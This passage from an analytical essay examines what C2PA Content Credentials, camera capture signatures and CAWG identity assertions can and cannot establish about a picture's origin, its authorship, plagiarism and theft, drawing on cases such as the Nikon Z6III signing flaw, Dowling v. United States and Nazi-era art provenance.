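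The chain is still useful to the police. It shows that someone altered the video after the camera signed it and, if the program recorded the time, roughly when. The chain also still contains the camera's hash, because programs aren't allowed to redact hard bindings. If the police find a copy of the original, they can use the hash to confirm that it's the video the camera signed, and then look at the man's face. They would need other evidence to find out what he did.

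### Before the first signature

A program can also open a file that has no manifest, either because it never had one or because someone stripped it. The program then writes an ingredient assertion without a link to an earlier manifest. The assertion may include a name, format, thumbnail and description. The program lists "opened" and the user's edits as usual, then signs the new manifest. However old the photograph is and however many people have retouched it, the chain begins at this signature. Even a list marked as complete can cover only what happened while the program had the file open.

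The program may be able to recover some of the lost history. If it finds a missing manifest through a soft binding, it can attach the manifest to the ingredient and note how it was found. The hash in the recovered manifest will usually not match the file, so C2PA expects validation errors. If the program itself called an AI model to make an unsigned picture, it can add its own label marking the ingredient as AI-generated.

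A chain can also have a gap in the middle. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a signed photograph that someone crops in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, then opens in one that does. If the old manifest is still attached, its hash won't match the cropped picture. The second program should record the failure, and C2PA treats that record as an explicit statement that someone acknowledged the errors and went ahead. A viewer who reads the validation results can tell that something happened to the photograph, but not that it was cropped.

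According to the explainer, the new signer "implicitly attests" to the crop, and people can still trust the picture based on who signed it. This can be true only in a weak sense. The signer has accepted the cropped picture as a starting point, but its program never had the uncropped one and can't detect what the crop removed. The argument is reasonable for a newspaper that signs its own pictures and knows its photographers, but much weaker for a software company whose program signs whatever its customers open.

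Someone can discard a photograph's signed history by taking a screenshot of the photograph. A program that supports Content Credentials may accurately record the screenshot as "created" with the source type "screenCapture", and the new chain does not have to list the original photograph as an ingredient.

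## Signatures made by cameras and phones

An edit chain that begins with a screenshot offers little evidence about the event in the picture. A chain that begins in a camera offers more, because the device that made the first signature was present when the picture was taken. Camera and phone makers have tried several ways of linking that signature to the light that reached the sensor.

### From the sensor to the signature

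Devices that sign their own pictures follow roughly the same steps:

1. The device stores a secret key in protected hardware, where ordinary software can't read it.
2. Someone presses the shutter, and the sensor measures the light that falls on it.
3. A processor turns the measurements into a picture, usually a JPEG.
4. Software adds facts about the capture, such as the model of the device, the exposure settings, the time and sometimes the location.
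5. The device hashes the picture and these facts, and the protected hardware signs the result.

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a version of this for Canon cameras, in which special firmware hashes the pixels and the metadata together. The time comes from a server and the position from GPS.

Step 1 uses protected hardware because camera makers once stored keys less carefully. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes how the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised both companies' authentication systems.

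Even if nobody can extract the key, the picture in step 5 may not have come from the sensor in step 2. Signing software on an ordinary phone can attest only that it received certain pixels. Jang notes that the connection between sensor and processor is normally neither encrypted nor authenticated, so someone who tampers with the hardware can substitute other data, and the phone will treat it as the camera's. Jang proposes that the sensor and processor first verify each other's identity. The sensor would then encrypt each frame, add a code that exposes any alteration, and number the frames so that nobody can replay an old one. Processing and signing would take place in a trusted execution environment.

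### What the device measured and what it was told

The sensor measures only light. The exposure settings are also fairly direct evidence, since the camera's controls set them. The time comes from a clock, which the user can change on most devices. The location usually comes from the operating system, which gets it from satellite signals and other sources. A caption or a photographer's name comes from whoever typed it.

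Jang's design would take the time and location from trusted hardware without passing them through the operating system. This would stop a malicious program from altering the coordinates before the device signs them, but it wouldn't correct an error like the one that recorded a photographer's location as Lyon instead of Geneva.

In September 2024 IPTC, a standards body for news media, added the term "computational capture" to its vocabulary of digital sources. It covers pictures in which an algorithm does more than record what reached the sensor, as happens on modern smartphones. A signed phone photograph is therefore the result of this processing, and a viewer can't recover the sensor's original measurements from it.

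### Three designs

According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 signs the finished picture, attaching Content Credentials to every JPEG it takes. The phone generates the signing keys inside a security chip, the Titan M2. Before certifying a key, Google's certificate authority checks that the request comes from a genuine phone, that the phone started up securely, that its software is recent enough and that the app is registered. It doesn't check the user's identity. The phone uses each key for only one picture, so that nobody can link photographs through their certificates.

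The Pixel has a second clock, which the user can't set. The phone synchronizes this clock when online and keeps it running offline as long as the phone stays on, so the phone can issue its own time-stamps without a signal. The evidence of location is weaker, since the phone keeps its GPS data in the exclusion range, which the signature doesn't cover.

Sony's cameras can make two kinds of signature. The first is a C2PA signature, for which Sony supplies a free default certificate. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* warns that this certificate does not guarantee a valid C2PA signature, and advises customers who need a valid signature to use a certificate equivalent to those on a trust list. The second is Sony's own authenticity signature, which shows that a Sony camera took the picture. The camera makes it with a key in its chipset. News organizations check this signature on a paid Sony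 website, which also checks a time supplied by a server and, for still pictures, looks for altered areas.

Sony's cameras also measure depth, through the same lens and on the same sensor as the picture, because Sony says a signature alone can't distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor. The website uses the depth data to judge whether the subject was three-dimensional. Sony (2025) extended the check to video in October, though one of the first five video models, the PXW-Z300 camcorder, doesn't support it. A reader who opens the published picture in an ordinary C2PA validator can see its editing history but can't run the depth check. The newspaper can publish a link to Sony's report, but the service that provides the link is still in beta.

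In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro, whose main sensor can sign every pixel it records. If the user has chosen Reference mode, Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers develop the signed sensor data into a reference image that nobody can alter. It appears beside the ordinary photograph so that viewers can compare the two. C2PA's edit chains usually don't allow this comparison, because the published file leaves out the original. However, viewers have to spot the differences by eye, and the comparison doesn't show who made an edit or when.

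According to text in a test version of iOS 27, which MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) reported that August, the phone sends the servers the raw image, the sensor's signatures, its hardware identifiers and a time frame for the capture. The servers check whether that camera took the picture and return an authenticated version with its own identifier. Apple itself receives the sensor data, a hash and the result, but not the raw photograph. Apple can refuse pictures from a sensor that may have been compromised and cancel that sensor's past authentications.

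Apple's announcement of the feature doesn't mention C2PA, so a reference image may not come with a Content Credential. At launch the feature was unavailable in China, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could view reference images but not capture them.

| | Pixel 10 | Sony cameras | iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device signs | The finished JPEG | The picture or video, with depth data on most models | Data from the sensor |
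| When it signs | Every JPEG from the camera app | After the user installs a licence | In Reference mode |
| Source of the time | A clock the user can't set | A server | A time frame for the capture |
| Who can check | Anyone with a C2PA validator | Subscribers, for the depth data and Sony's own signature | Apple's servers, which return a result for others to view |
| Defence against photographed screens | None described | Depth data | None described |

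### The strongest fact on offer

At its best, a capture signature establishes that this device recorded this light at about this time. If D is the device, L the light and t₁ and t₂ the earliest and latest possible times, then:

valid capture signature, and a device that works as designed ⇒ D recorded L between t₁ and t₂

Each term has limits. On a Pixel, D identifies only the model, Pixel 10, because Google designed the certificates to conceal which phone signed. L is the light after processing, unless the sensor itself signs. The gap between t₁ and t₂ depends on how good the clock is.

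This fact is still valuable, and it is hard to establish for an unsigned picture. It rules out an AI image that someone generated on a computer and saved as a photograph. It also sets a latest date for what the picture shows. If a phone signed a photograph of a collapsed bridge on Tuesday, the photograph can't show a collapse that happened on Wednesday. It could still show a collapse from ten years ago if the phone was pointed at an old news report on a television.

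### Two security failures

Cameras sometimes sign images that they did not capture. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025 to protect people in the imaging industry from falsified pictures. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in the camera's software. He first used it to get a valid signature for a photograph from a camera that had no certificate. Later he got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera made the signature itself, so Horshack didn't need to extract the key.

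Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

Nikon revoked Horshack's certificate in September 2025, although Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published on 22 September, quotes an email Nikon sent customers late the previous week, which said it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. By then, Horshack's forgeries already failed if he made a validator check for revocation. The summary by Golaszewski and colleagues, dated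 23 April 2026, also supports the earlier date because it places the revocation more than six months before one of their tests.

The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance", which applied to real news pictures as well as the pug image. The news pictures and their manifests hadn't changed, but nobody could tell from the signatures alone which images were genuine.

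The security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated the second failure, on Android phones, in August 2026. Someone who gains full control of a phone's operating system can have it sign fabricated images as though its camera had taken them. The keys never leave the security chip, but the chip signs what the compromised system gives it. Google acknowledged the vulnerability and marked the report "Won't fix (infeasible)", saying a real solution would require an impractical redesign of the operating system.

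Lynch and Hanna had written a year earlier that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. Pixel Camera has the highest security rating that C2PA had defined when they wrote, so the rating does not protect against this kind of attack. They also wrote that Google was helping C2PA define levels that put more of the protection in hardware. A sensor that signs its own data, as Apple describes, should be harder to attack in this way, because the data is signed before the operating system can change the picture.

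The two phone designs also differ in what their makers can do after a forgery. Apple can cancel all of one sensor's authentications. If a Pixel produces a hundred forgeries and someone exposes one, that forgery's certificate won't help anyone find the other ninety-nine, because each has a different key. Google accepted this limitation to protect privacy.

### How much an expensive forgery helps

Defenders of capture signatures reply that a signature can be useful even if it can be forged. Many people who pass off AI pictures as real don't remove a visible watermark, and very few would take over a phone's operating system. Critics answer that people will learn to trust the label on signed photographs, which will make the rare forgery more convincing. They add that one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for many others, so the skill needed to compromise a phone would hardly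 matter.

How strongly a capture signature suggests that a picture is genuine depends on who might have faked it. As an invented example, suppose half of genuine photographs have a signature. If only 1 in 1,000 casual fakes has one, a signature multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 500. If well-funded forgers can get a signature onto 1 fake in 5, it multiplies the odds by only 2.5. An insurer looking at a photograph of a dented car is probably closer to the first case. An editor with a picture that could decide an election should assume the second and ask for other evidence.

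### What a flawless camera would miss

Better engineering could bring the second figure closer to the first. But even if nobody could forge a signature and the recorded light, settings, time and location were always right, some questions about the photograph would remain open.

The camera may have been pointed at a screen. Jang wants an unforgeable link between a physical event and its digital representation, but a monitor showing an AI-generated video is also a physical event, and Jang's secure pipeline would sign a photograph of it. Devices can check for screens, as Sony's depth data shows, but a flat reading doesn't always mean a trick, because a reporter who photographs a leaked letter or a mural will also get one.

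Measuring depth does not reveal whether a scene was staged, even with a better sensor or finer resolution. Suppose a signed photograph shows a man handing an envelope to a police officer in a car park. He could be paying a bribe, or both men could be actors posing for a training course poster. The light, distances, time and place are the same in both histories, so the camera writes the same manifest. The two histories are therefore a same-record pair for whether anyone bribed a police officer.

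The camera doesn't record whether the two men know they are being photographed or whether they agreed to it. A photographer standing in front of them will usually get a different picture from one hiding behind a parked van, but a long lens and a subject who is looking away can remove the difference.

The signed data also doesn't show whether the photographer had a right to be in the car park. Accurate coordinates could place the camera on a private site, and a lawyer could look up who owns the land, but an invited guest and a trespasser could stand in the same spot at the same time. The owner's permission might be in an email or a conversation at the gate, which the camera doesn't record.

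The signature doesn't identify the person who held the camera. Google's system verifies the phone and the app but is designed not to identify the user, so a thief who takes a picture with a stolen, unlocked Pixel gets the same credentials as its owner. Sony lets an organization buy licences in bulk and assign them to individual users, which gives a newspaper some idea of whose camera took a picture. The signature still wouldn't show that a colleague had borrowed the camera.

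## Authorship assertions and "plagiarized"

A camera's signature doesn't show who was holding the camera. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers anyone who wants to record a person or organization to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), whose identity assertion ties a name to a file. In one of CAWG's examples, a design by an artist named Charlie goes viral without a name on it, and Charlie decides to attach one to everything from then on. This should help honest viewers find Charlie, but it is less clear what it does if someone else puts their own name on Charlie's design.

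### Two signatures on one file

An identity assertion adds a second signature inside the manifest. The program that makes the manifest still signs the claim. The second signature concerns the "named actor", usually a person or an organization.

The program first prepares the other assertions and lists those that the named actor will stand behind. The list must include a₁, the hard binding to the picture, and may include others, such as a₂, the list of edits. If r is the named actor's role, K the key that goes with the credential and H the hash function, then:

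payload = (H(a₁), H(a₂), r)

identity assertion = payload and Sign(K, payload)

The program adds this assertion to the manifest and signs the claim. Because the payload includes the hard binding, moving the assertion to a different picture causes a mismatch. Assertions outside the list, such as a caption that a picture editor added, have only the program's signature.

Someone could still build a new manifest around a genuine identity assertion, for the same picture, and add statements that the photographer never saw. To guard against this, the Creator Assertions Working Group's 2024 draft included optional fields that describe in advance what else the manifest should contain. The current version, 1.3, omits one of these fields and others like it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026), which reported the approval of version 1.3 in August, described this as one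 of the main changes and said that no known software had used the fields.

### Who checks the name

Organizations such as newspapers can sign with their own key and certificate. Few individuals have a signing key, so CAWG lets a company called an identity claims aggregator collect evidence of who they are and sign for them. The evidence can be a government document, membership of an organization, or control of a social media account or a crypto wallet.

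In CAWG's example, Alice proves her identity to the aggregator once, and the aggregator keeps the result. Whenever she finishes a picture, her program sends the aggregator the payload and a token for her account. The aggregator returns a signed credential that connects her identity to that file, although it hasn't seen her work on the picture.

Viewers also have to trust the aggregator. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature proves only that whoever controls an identifier signed the credential. Anyone can create one kind of identifier, and an attacker could use it to claim any name. The Initiative's software therefore treats aggregators as untrusted unless they are on an explicit list.

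Ordinary cameras are a poor place to keep such credentials, because they often can't restrict who uses them. CAWG recommends that a camera not name people unless it can access something more secure, such as a digital wallet.

### What the role means

The payload may include a role. CAWG's draft lists seven: primary author, secondary author, editor, producer, publisher, sponsor and translator. Programs may add others. CAWG advises readers to take the signature as a sign of the named actor's "authorization of or active participation in" the production of the file. A company could therefore truthfully sign a photograph that it commissioned but did not take.

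Perry and Scouten (2025) use stronger wording in *C2PA & CAWG*, saying that the named actor "produced the content". They also say in these slides that the assertion is typically meant to indicate authorization or active participation, so "produced" is probably shorthand. But someone who sees a name beside a picture is likely to assume that the named actor produced it.

No part of the process establishes that the role is true. If A is the named actor and x the file, then:

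valid identity assertion from a trusted issuer ⇒ A's credential is attached to the statement "A has role r in x"

Dworschak (2025), in a proposal to CAWG from the company Yakoa, says individuals have "self-certified" their role and involvement, and concludes that the statement "merits limited trust". Dworschak suggests adding stronger credentials, including digital driving licences. These would make the name more reliable, but they wouldn't show whether the named person made the work.

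CAWG may be moving towards more careful language. The Decentralized Identity Foundation reported that a task force on CAWG's terminology has split "creator" into "content creator" and "asset creator". The distinction seems to be between the person who paints a picture and the person who makes a signed file of it.

### Adobe and LinkedIn

Adobe's free Content Authenticity app acts as an aggregator for individuals. According to Adobe's *Manage Preferences*, users can add either a name verified through LinkedIn or the unverified name on their Adobe account, and viewers can see whether the name is verified. Users can also connect social media accounts by logging in to them. The name on a LinkedIn profile may differ from the legal name on the user's documents, so users can go by a professional name. Adobe Premiere supports the same settings, but Photoshop and Lightroom have their own, which don't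 include a verified name.

The app signs existing files. Adobe explains that users upload up to 50 JPG or PNG files at a time, choose what to include and download signed copies. No step requires them to show that they made the pictures. The intruder who copied a photograph from someone's online account could remove any manifest, upload the file and download a copy with his own verified name.

He would be taking a risk, because his real name would be attached to a false claim of authorship. People who can be traced are less likely to lie, so the verified name is some evidence of authorship. How much it deters them depends on how likely the photographer is to find the copy.

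LinkedIn supplies some of these names and also displays the results. When a member posts a picture with Content Credentials, viewers can use an icon to open a panel showing a name, a date and the tools used. Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs* says that the panel reveals who made the image and that "the evidence of ownership is already in the image file itself". But CAWG explicitly warns against taking an identity assertion as conveying ownership, because people often transfer rights outside the digital realm. The panel doesn't necessarily reveal who made the image either, since the name belongs to whoever arranged the signature.

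### What plagiarism requires

The word "plagiarism" comes from the Latin for a kidnapper, which the Roman poet Martial used for a man who passed off Martial's verses as his own. In 2009 the academic-integrity researcher Teddi Fishman proposed a more exact definition. Under it, a plagiarist uses words, ideas or other work from an identifiable source without crediting it, where people legitimately expect original authorship, and does so for some benefit, not necessarily money.

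The American judge Richard Posner, in *The Little Book of Plagiarism* (2007), called plagiarism a kind of intellectual fraud. He emphasized reliance, meaning that the deception leads the reader to do something, such as buy the book or give the essay a high mark. On this view, a judge who signs an opinion that a law clerk drafted is not a plagiarist, because lawyers know about the practice and expect it.

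Fishman and Posner differ over details, but three elements are enough to test the record:

plagiarized = copied from a source, and presented as one's own, and credit was due

Copyright infringement differs from plagiarism, and either can occur without the other. Someone who prints a pirate edition of a novel with the novelist's name on the cover infringes copyright but doesn't plagiarize. A student plagiarizes without infringing by handing in an essay bought from its author, with the author's permission. Copyright also expires and doesn't protect ideas, but a scholar can still plagiarize a theory or a centuries-old text.

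Plagiarism and copyright infringement also differ in how much the copier's state of mind matters. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", although the judge believed that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. If plagiarism is fraud, Harrison wasn't a plagiarist, because fraud requires intent. A licence could settle an infringement dispute but wouldn't make the student's essay her own work.

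### Copying with and without a file

A manifest can record copying if the copier's program handled the source as a file. CAWG imagines a musician, Eve, who signs her songs so that people can trace samples back to her. If another musician imports Eve's track, their program can list it as an ingredient, and Eve's identity assertion may still be attached. The ingredient is then strong evidence that the new song includes her work.

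An entry naming Eve may also count as credit. Someone who leaves her name in the record has done little to conceal her contribution, so the clearest records of copying will often come from people who weren't plagiarizing. Some may still be plagiarizing, because listeners who see only the performer's name on a streaming service may think the performer wrote the beat. Whether an entry two manifests back is enough credit depends on what musicians and listeners expect.

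A plagiarist can easily avoid having the source recorded as an ingredient by retyping an essay, copying a painting by eye or playing a tune from memory. Because the program never had the source, it may truthfully record the new file as "created" and its list of actions as complete. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* explains that a camera also signs a photograph of someone else's print like any other picture.

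Someone can plagiarize an idea without copying any of the source's wording. A historian who takes another historian's explanation of a war and puts it in new words has no earlier file to declare, unless the program treats her notes as one.

### The author's name and the duty to give credit

An identity assertion records the second element, presentation as one's own, much better than the other two. If a person uses their credential to sign as primary author, the manifest contains a fairly direct claim of authorship. But people make most such claims elsewhere, on title pages, exhibition labels and application forms. A plagiarist wary of leaving evidence can omit the identity assertion and write their name in the caption instead.

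The manifest has no standard entry for whether credit was due. Suppose an art student copies a Vermeer on a tablet, working by eye, and signs the file as its primary author. She might then submit it to a class on copying old masters, where everyone knows it is a copy, or to a competition for original designs. The signed file is the same in both cases because she signs it before submitting it, but only the competition entry is plagiarized.

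The competition's judges know without the manifest that entrants must submit original work, and they may know from the entry form that the student presented the design as hers. Readers who know this much often need to find out only whether the work was copied.

### A second Keats

A student types a sonnet into a program, which signs the finished PDF with her verified name and the role of primary author. She enters it for a prize for original poetry. In one possible history she composed the sonnet herself before typing it, and in another she memorized a friend's unpublished sonnet. She types the same words at the same times in both, so the manifests are identical. The two histories are a same-record pair for whether the sonnet is plagiarized.

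The two histories don't require a coincidence, because in the first the friend may never have written a sonnet. The pair also works, though less plausibly, if the earlier poem exists in both. In the 1936 copyright case *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, the American judge Learned Hand imagined a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and who "by some magic" composed it anew. Hand wrote that this man would be an author and could hold a copyright in the poem, though other people would remain free to copy Keats's version.

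In Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939), a twentieth-century French writer sets out to produce passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word without copying them. Although the case seems similar, Menard has read the book before, so he doesn't meet Hand's condition. A sceptic could say that he is quoting from memory.

In practice, nobody would believe that a second poet had independently written a poem by Keats. The chance of producing the same 50 lines is negligible, so a match with a poem the writer could have seen is nearly conclusive evidence of copying. That evidence comes from comparing the two poems, and a manifest for one of them can add little except a date and a name. Shorter or more constrained works are harder to judge. Two tourists at the same viewpoint can take almost the same photograph, and two designers may both draw a wheat sheaf for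 a bakery.

### The first to sign

A date can help when two people claim the same work. If m is the time when someone made the work and t is a trustworthy time-stamp on a signed copy, then:

m ≤ t

As with the signed photograph of a collapsed bridge, a time-stamp gives only the latest date by which the work could have been made, but that can be enough to clear someone of copying. If a composer has a demo with a genuine time-stamp from January, she can't have copied it from a song that someone else wrote in March, however similar the two are.

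The date of a signature doesn't establish which of two works was made first. Suppose person A signs a picture in 2024 and person B signs the same picture in 2026. A's copy existed by 2024 and B's by 2026, but B may have painted the original in 2015 and not signed it until 2026.

The earlier time-stamp is still evidence for A, because makers usually have a work before anyone else does. It is strongest if B normally signs work before showing it to anyone, because if B were the maker, A would have had little chance to sign it first. It is weak for old pictures, because millions of photographs were online before any camera could attach Content Credentials, and anyone with a copy of one can be the first to sign it.

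In a harm assessment from December 2021, C2PA acknowledged that its specifications do not legally establish ownership, and that "malicious or erroneous ownership claims could happen", for example with legacy media or after a security breach. The June 2024 version (C2PA, 2024) still lists "creative ownership impersonation", in which someone uses assertions to make an apparent claim to another creator's work. Its example is a company that sells digital tokens of images whose licences don't allow it. A separate entry covers people who deliberately attach false provenance to existing media that had none.

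In 2021 C2PA advised software makers to consider ways for people to get redress, and otherwise left consumers to judge the signer. Judging the signer doesn't help much with a false claim of authorship, because the signer may be a reputable company that has correctly reported the impostor's name.

Real authors often have better evidence than the first signature. A photographer may have the frames taken just before and after the disputed one, and a painter may have signed sketches from weeks earlier. Someone who copied only the finished work would have to fabricate these and would have trouble getting early time-stamps for them.

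CAWG has also discussed how to help people who sign anonymously and later want to identify themselves. Perry and Scouten describe "identity hooks", in which a program would create a separate key for every file and keep a private record of which key belongs to which file. The owner could later use a key to prove a connection to its file without revealing which other files are theirs. This would help an artist who had signed anonymously, but an impostor's program would create a key for a copied picture in the same way.

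### Searching for a match

The records considered so far belong to one file, but plagiarism involves two works. A fingerprint search can find the second work. A fingerprint is an identifier that software computes from the media itself, so a search can match a picture against a database even if the picture has no embedded data, as the Content Authenticity Initiative notes. Adobe stores credentials from its app in a public cloud and links them to the work with fingerprints and invisible watermarks.

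If Charlie signs a design in March and an impostor uploads a screenshot of it in June, a database search could find Charlie's credential and its earlier date. The impostor's manifest alone could never show this. The record being tested now includes the database as well as the manifest, so it can distinguish some histories that would have left the same manifest.

A match still shows only that two works are similar, not that one was copied from the other. Two matching pictures may both come from a third that nobody registered. The search won't find the sonnet if the friend never put it online, and a fingerprint designed to survive resizing may not match a painting to a copy made by hand. C2PA's 2024 assessment also warns that searching with a thumbnail or another low-quality image can return the wrong work, and its 2021 assessment recommends that a person check the matches.

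An impostor can also register a work first. If someone signs Charlie's old viral design before Charlie does, a search may return the impostor's name. When Charlie later uploads the original, the dates will make it look like the copy.

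## Ownership, licences and "stolen"

The person who made a picture may not own the copyright. In Britain and the United States, employers normally own the copyright in pictures that staff photographers take for their jobs, and freelancers may have sold theirs. So even a perfect record of who made a picture would not show whose permission was needed to copy it.

The base of "stolen" has three parts:

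stolen = someone had title to a thing, and another person took it, and the owner did not agree

Title, the legal right to a thing, usually depends on a series of earlier transfers, much as in Nozick's account of just holdings. An owner can give permission in a signed licence, in a remark over lunch, or through a long habit, such as a photographer letting the village newsletter use her pictures.

In criminal law, theft can also depend on the taker's state of mind. Under England's *Theft Act 1968*, taking property is theft only if the taker acts dishonestly and intends to deprive the owner of it permanently. Takers are not dishonest if they believe that the owner would consent knowing the circumstances or, unless they are trustees, that reasonable steps would not reveal who the owner is. A taker who is willing to pay can still be dishonest.

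A manifest signed before someone uses a work without permission can't record what that person believed, but it can make some of their claims about what they believed less credible. For example, a designer who copies a picture with the licensor's phone number in its metadata can hardly claim that the owner was impossible to find.

### Stealing what the owner still has

Unlike the owner of a stolen bicycle, the photographer still has her photograph after the intruder downloads it, and courts have often treated this difference as decisive.

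In *Oxford v Moss* (England, 1978), a civil engineering student at Liverpool University got hold of the paper for his coming exam, read it and put it back. He had never meant to keep the paper, so prosecutors charged him with stealing the questions, as "intangible property". The High Court ruled that information is not property under the law of theft. *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (The Press, 1978) reports that one of the judges said any layman would call the conduct cheating and that it deserved condemnation, but that it was not a crime.

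The law firm Macfarlanes considers the ruling still good authority. Its article *Stop! Thief..?* says that an employee who memorizes a confidential document has not committed theft, but that one who downloads it to a USB stick has arguably stolen the copy, because the file itself has moved. This argument seems weak, since downloading creates a new file on the stick and leaves the company's file where it was. Prosecutors may have a stronger case under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to access computer data knowing that the access is unauthorized. A court could convict the photographer's intruder under that Act without deciding whether copying a photograph can be theft.

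The leading American case is *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling, a collector, and a business partner pressed thousands of records of unreleased Elvis Presley performances without licences for the songs. A federal statute made it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing them to be "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". The lower court saw no difference between a copyright owner's rights and other kinds of ownership, but the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute didn't cover these records, because it required someone to have physically taken the goods. A person who infringes a copyright doesn't gain physical control of it or wholly deprive the owner of its use. Dowling's convictions for copyright infringement stood, since he hadn't appealed them.

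The Supreme Court left open whether a record made from a stolen source is itself stolen. One of Dowling's albums included material from unreleased master tapes in the record company's inventory. Prosecutors argued that the tapes had left the archive without permission and that this made the records stolen goods. One reason the Court didn't rule on this argument was that the indictment hadn't mentioned it.

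American courts haven't always required a physical object. In *United States v. Collins*, an appeals court refused to read a statute on government property so narrowly that it excluded intangible things such as computer time. But the court found little evidence that the defendant, a military intelligence analyst, had misused any intangible property, and it upheld the judgment because of his photocopying.

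These rulings don't settle what people may call theft in ordinary speech. The judges in Dowling's case accepted that people loosely associate infringement with wrongful taking. People who call unlicensed copying theft can argue that the owner has lost control over who uses her work, and perhaps a fee. Their opponents reply that she still has the work, and that she has lost a fee only if the copier would otherwise have paid. The two sides can agree on every fact about the intruder's download and disagree only about whether copying is a form of taking. The intruder's copy is just as hard to tell from the magazine's whether it is called "stolen" or "obtained without permission".

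### Provenance in the art trade

Museums and dealers also use "provenance", but to mean a list of owners. The list for a painting might begin with the artist and continue with a collector, her son, a dealer and a museum, showing when and how each later owner acquired it. Researchers pay special attention to the years 1933 to 1945, when the Nazis and their collaborators seized art from Jewish owners and others or forced them to sell it. They treat a gap in those years as a warning.

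A gap in an artwork's ownership record doesn't prove that it was stolen, though. The Washington Principles on Nazi-confiscated art, which 44 governments endorsed in 1998, call for allowances for gaps made unavoidable by the passage of time. A complete record can also mislead, because an entry such as "sold, Berlin, 1938" could mean that a family sold a painting for a fraction of its value to pay for their escape.

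C2PA defines provenance as understanding the history of a file and "its interaction with actors and other assets". In practice, manifests trace files and edits, though a generous reading of the definition could include buyers and sellers.

Gustav Klimt's portrait of Adele Bloch-Bauer illustrates the difference. The Nazi authorities seized it after her husband fled Austria in 1938, and a gallery in Vienna held it for decades. In 2006 an arbitration panel awarded it to his heirs, who sold it to a museum in New York. None of this required any change to the painting. If C2PA's standard actions applied to canvases, they could record that Klimt created the portrait and that a conservator retouched it, but not the seizure, the return or the sale.

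None of the standard actions is a sale, gift, inheritance, licence or seizure. The nearest is "published", but an owner, a licensee or a thief could publish a file. Earlier versions of the standard also had "copied" and "managed", which C2PA has since deprecated. "Copied" would describe what the intruder did, but an ordinary download doesn't add an entry to the manifest. A company may define its own "sold" action, but other companies' programs may not be able to interpret it.

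A gap in a painting's ownership is informative because honest owners can often fill it. But a Content Credential almost never records a sale, whether or not there was one:

P(no sale recorded | stolen) ≈ P(no sale recorded | bought) ≈ 1

The missing entry therefore leaves the odds of theft about where they were.

### Two copies at once

Suppose the photographer's picture has a manifest that her editing program signed before she stored the file online. The magazine, with its licence, and the intruder then download the same file, manifest included. If h is the history of these events, c₁ the magazine's copy, c₂ the intruder's and m(c) the manifest in a copy c, then:

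c₁ and c₂ are the same, bit for bit ⇒ m(c₁) = m(c₂)

stolen(h, c₁) = 0

stolen(h, c₂) = 1

The manifest doesn't determine whether a copy is stolen, because two copies with the same manifest can exist at the same time, one stolen and the other not. The example of the student's sonnet compares two alternative histories, but these copies exist in the same history. So even weak supervenience, which compares things only within one possible world, fails.

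This can happen even when the manifest is complete and accurate. A validator with the same settings will give both copies the same result, and every statement about how the photographer made and edited the picture will be equally true of both. A hash identifies a pattern of bits, which every exact copy shares, while a frame number identifies one bicycle. The police can put a stolen bicycle's frame number on a list and look for it, but if they did the same with the photograph's hash, they would also find the magazine's copy.

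"Stolen" therefore describes a relation between a holder and a copy, and that relation can change while the copy stays the same. For example, the photographer might settle with the intruder and sell him a licence. People could argue about whether his copy would then be legitimate or only forgiven, but they couldn't decide by inspecting the file, because the settlement wouldn't change it.

Keeping the manifest in an online repository doesn't help either. Both copies have the same hash and watermark, so both lead to the same manifest.

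### A different mark for each customer

The photographer could avoid this by giving each customer a different file. She could add the magazine's name to the manifest of its copy, or put a different invisible watermark in each copy she sells. The manifest can record that she added a watermark, because C2PA has one action for watermarks that lead back to a manifest and another for those that don't. The magazine's copy would then differ from the one in her account, and a copy without a customer's mark would be suspect.

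Marking each copy differently can show whose copy was leaked. Film studios have long done this with the preview copies they send to awards voters. In 2004 the body that awards the Oscars expelled an actor after marks on pirated films led investigators to tapes that studios had sent him. Similarly, a photographer who sells individually marked copies to 40 customers can tell which customer's copy turned up on a pirate site.

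But a mark distinguishes one delivery from another, and anyone who copies the delivered file also copies the mark. If a thief breaks into the magazine's server and copies the picture, the stolen copy will again be identical to the magazine's, including the magazine's name and the watermark. The photographer could mark every employee's copy separately, but a thief could copy one of those as well.

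The mark is more useful to someone who also knows where the copy is, because a file marked for the magazine is suspicious on a stranger's laptop but not on the magazine's server. The stranger may still have a good explanation, such as working for the magazine's printer or for a company that has bought the magazine and its picture archive. If the file did leak, the mark shows whose copy leaked, but not whether that customer sold it, lost it or had it stolen.

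### Licence metadata

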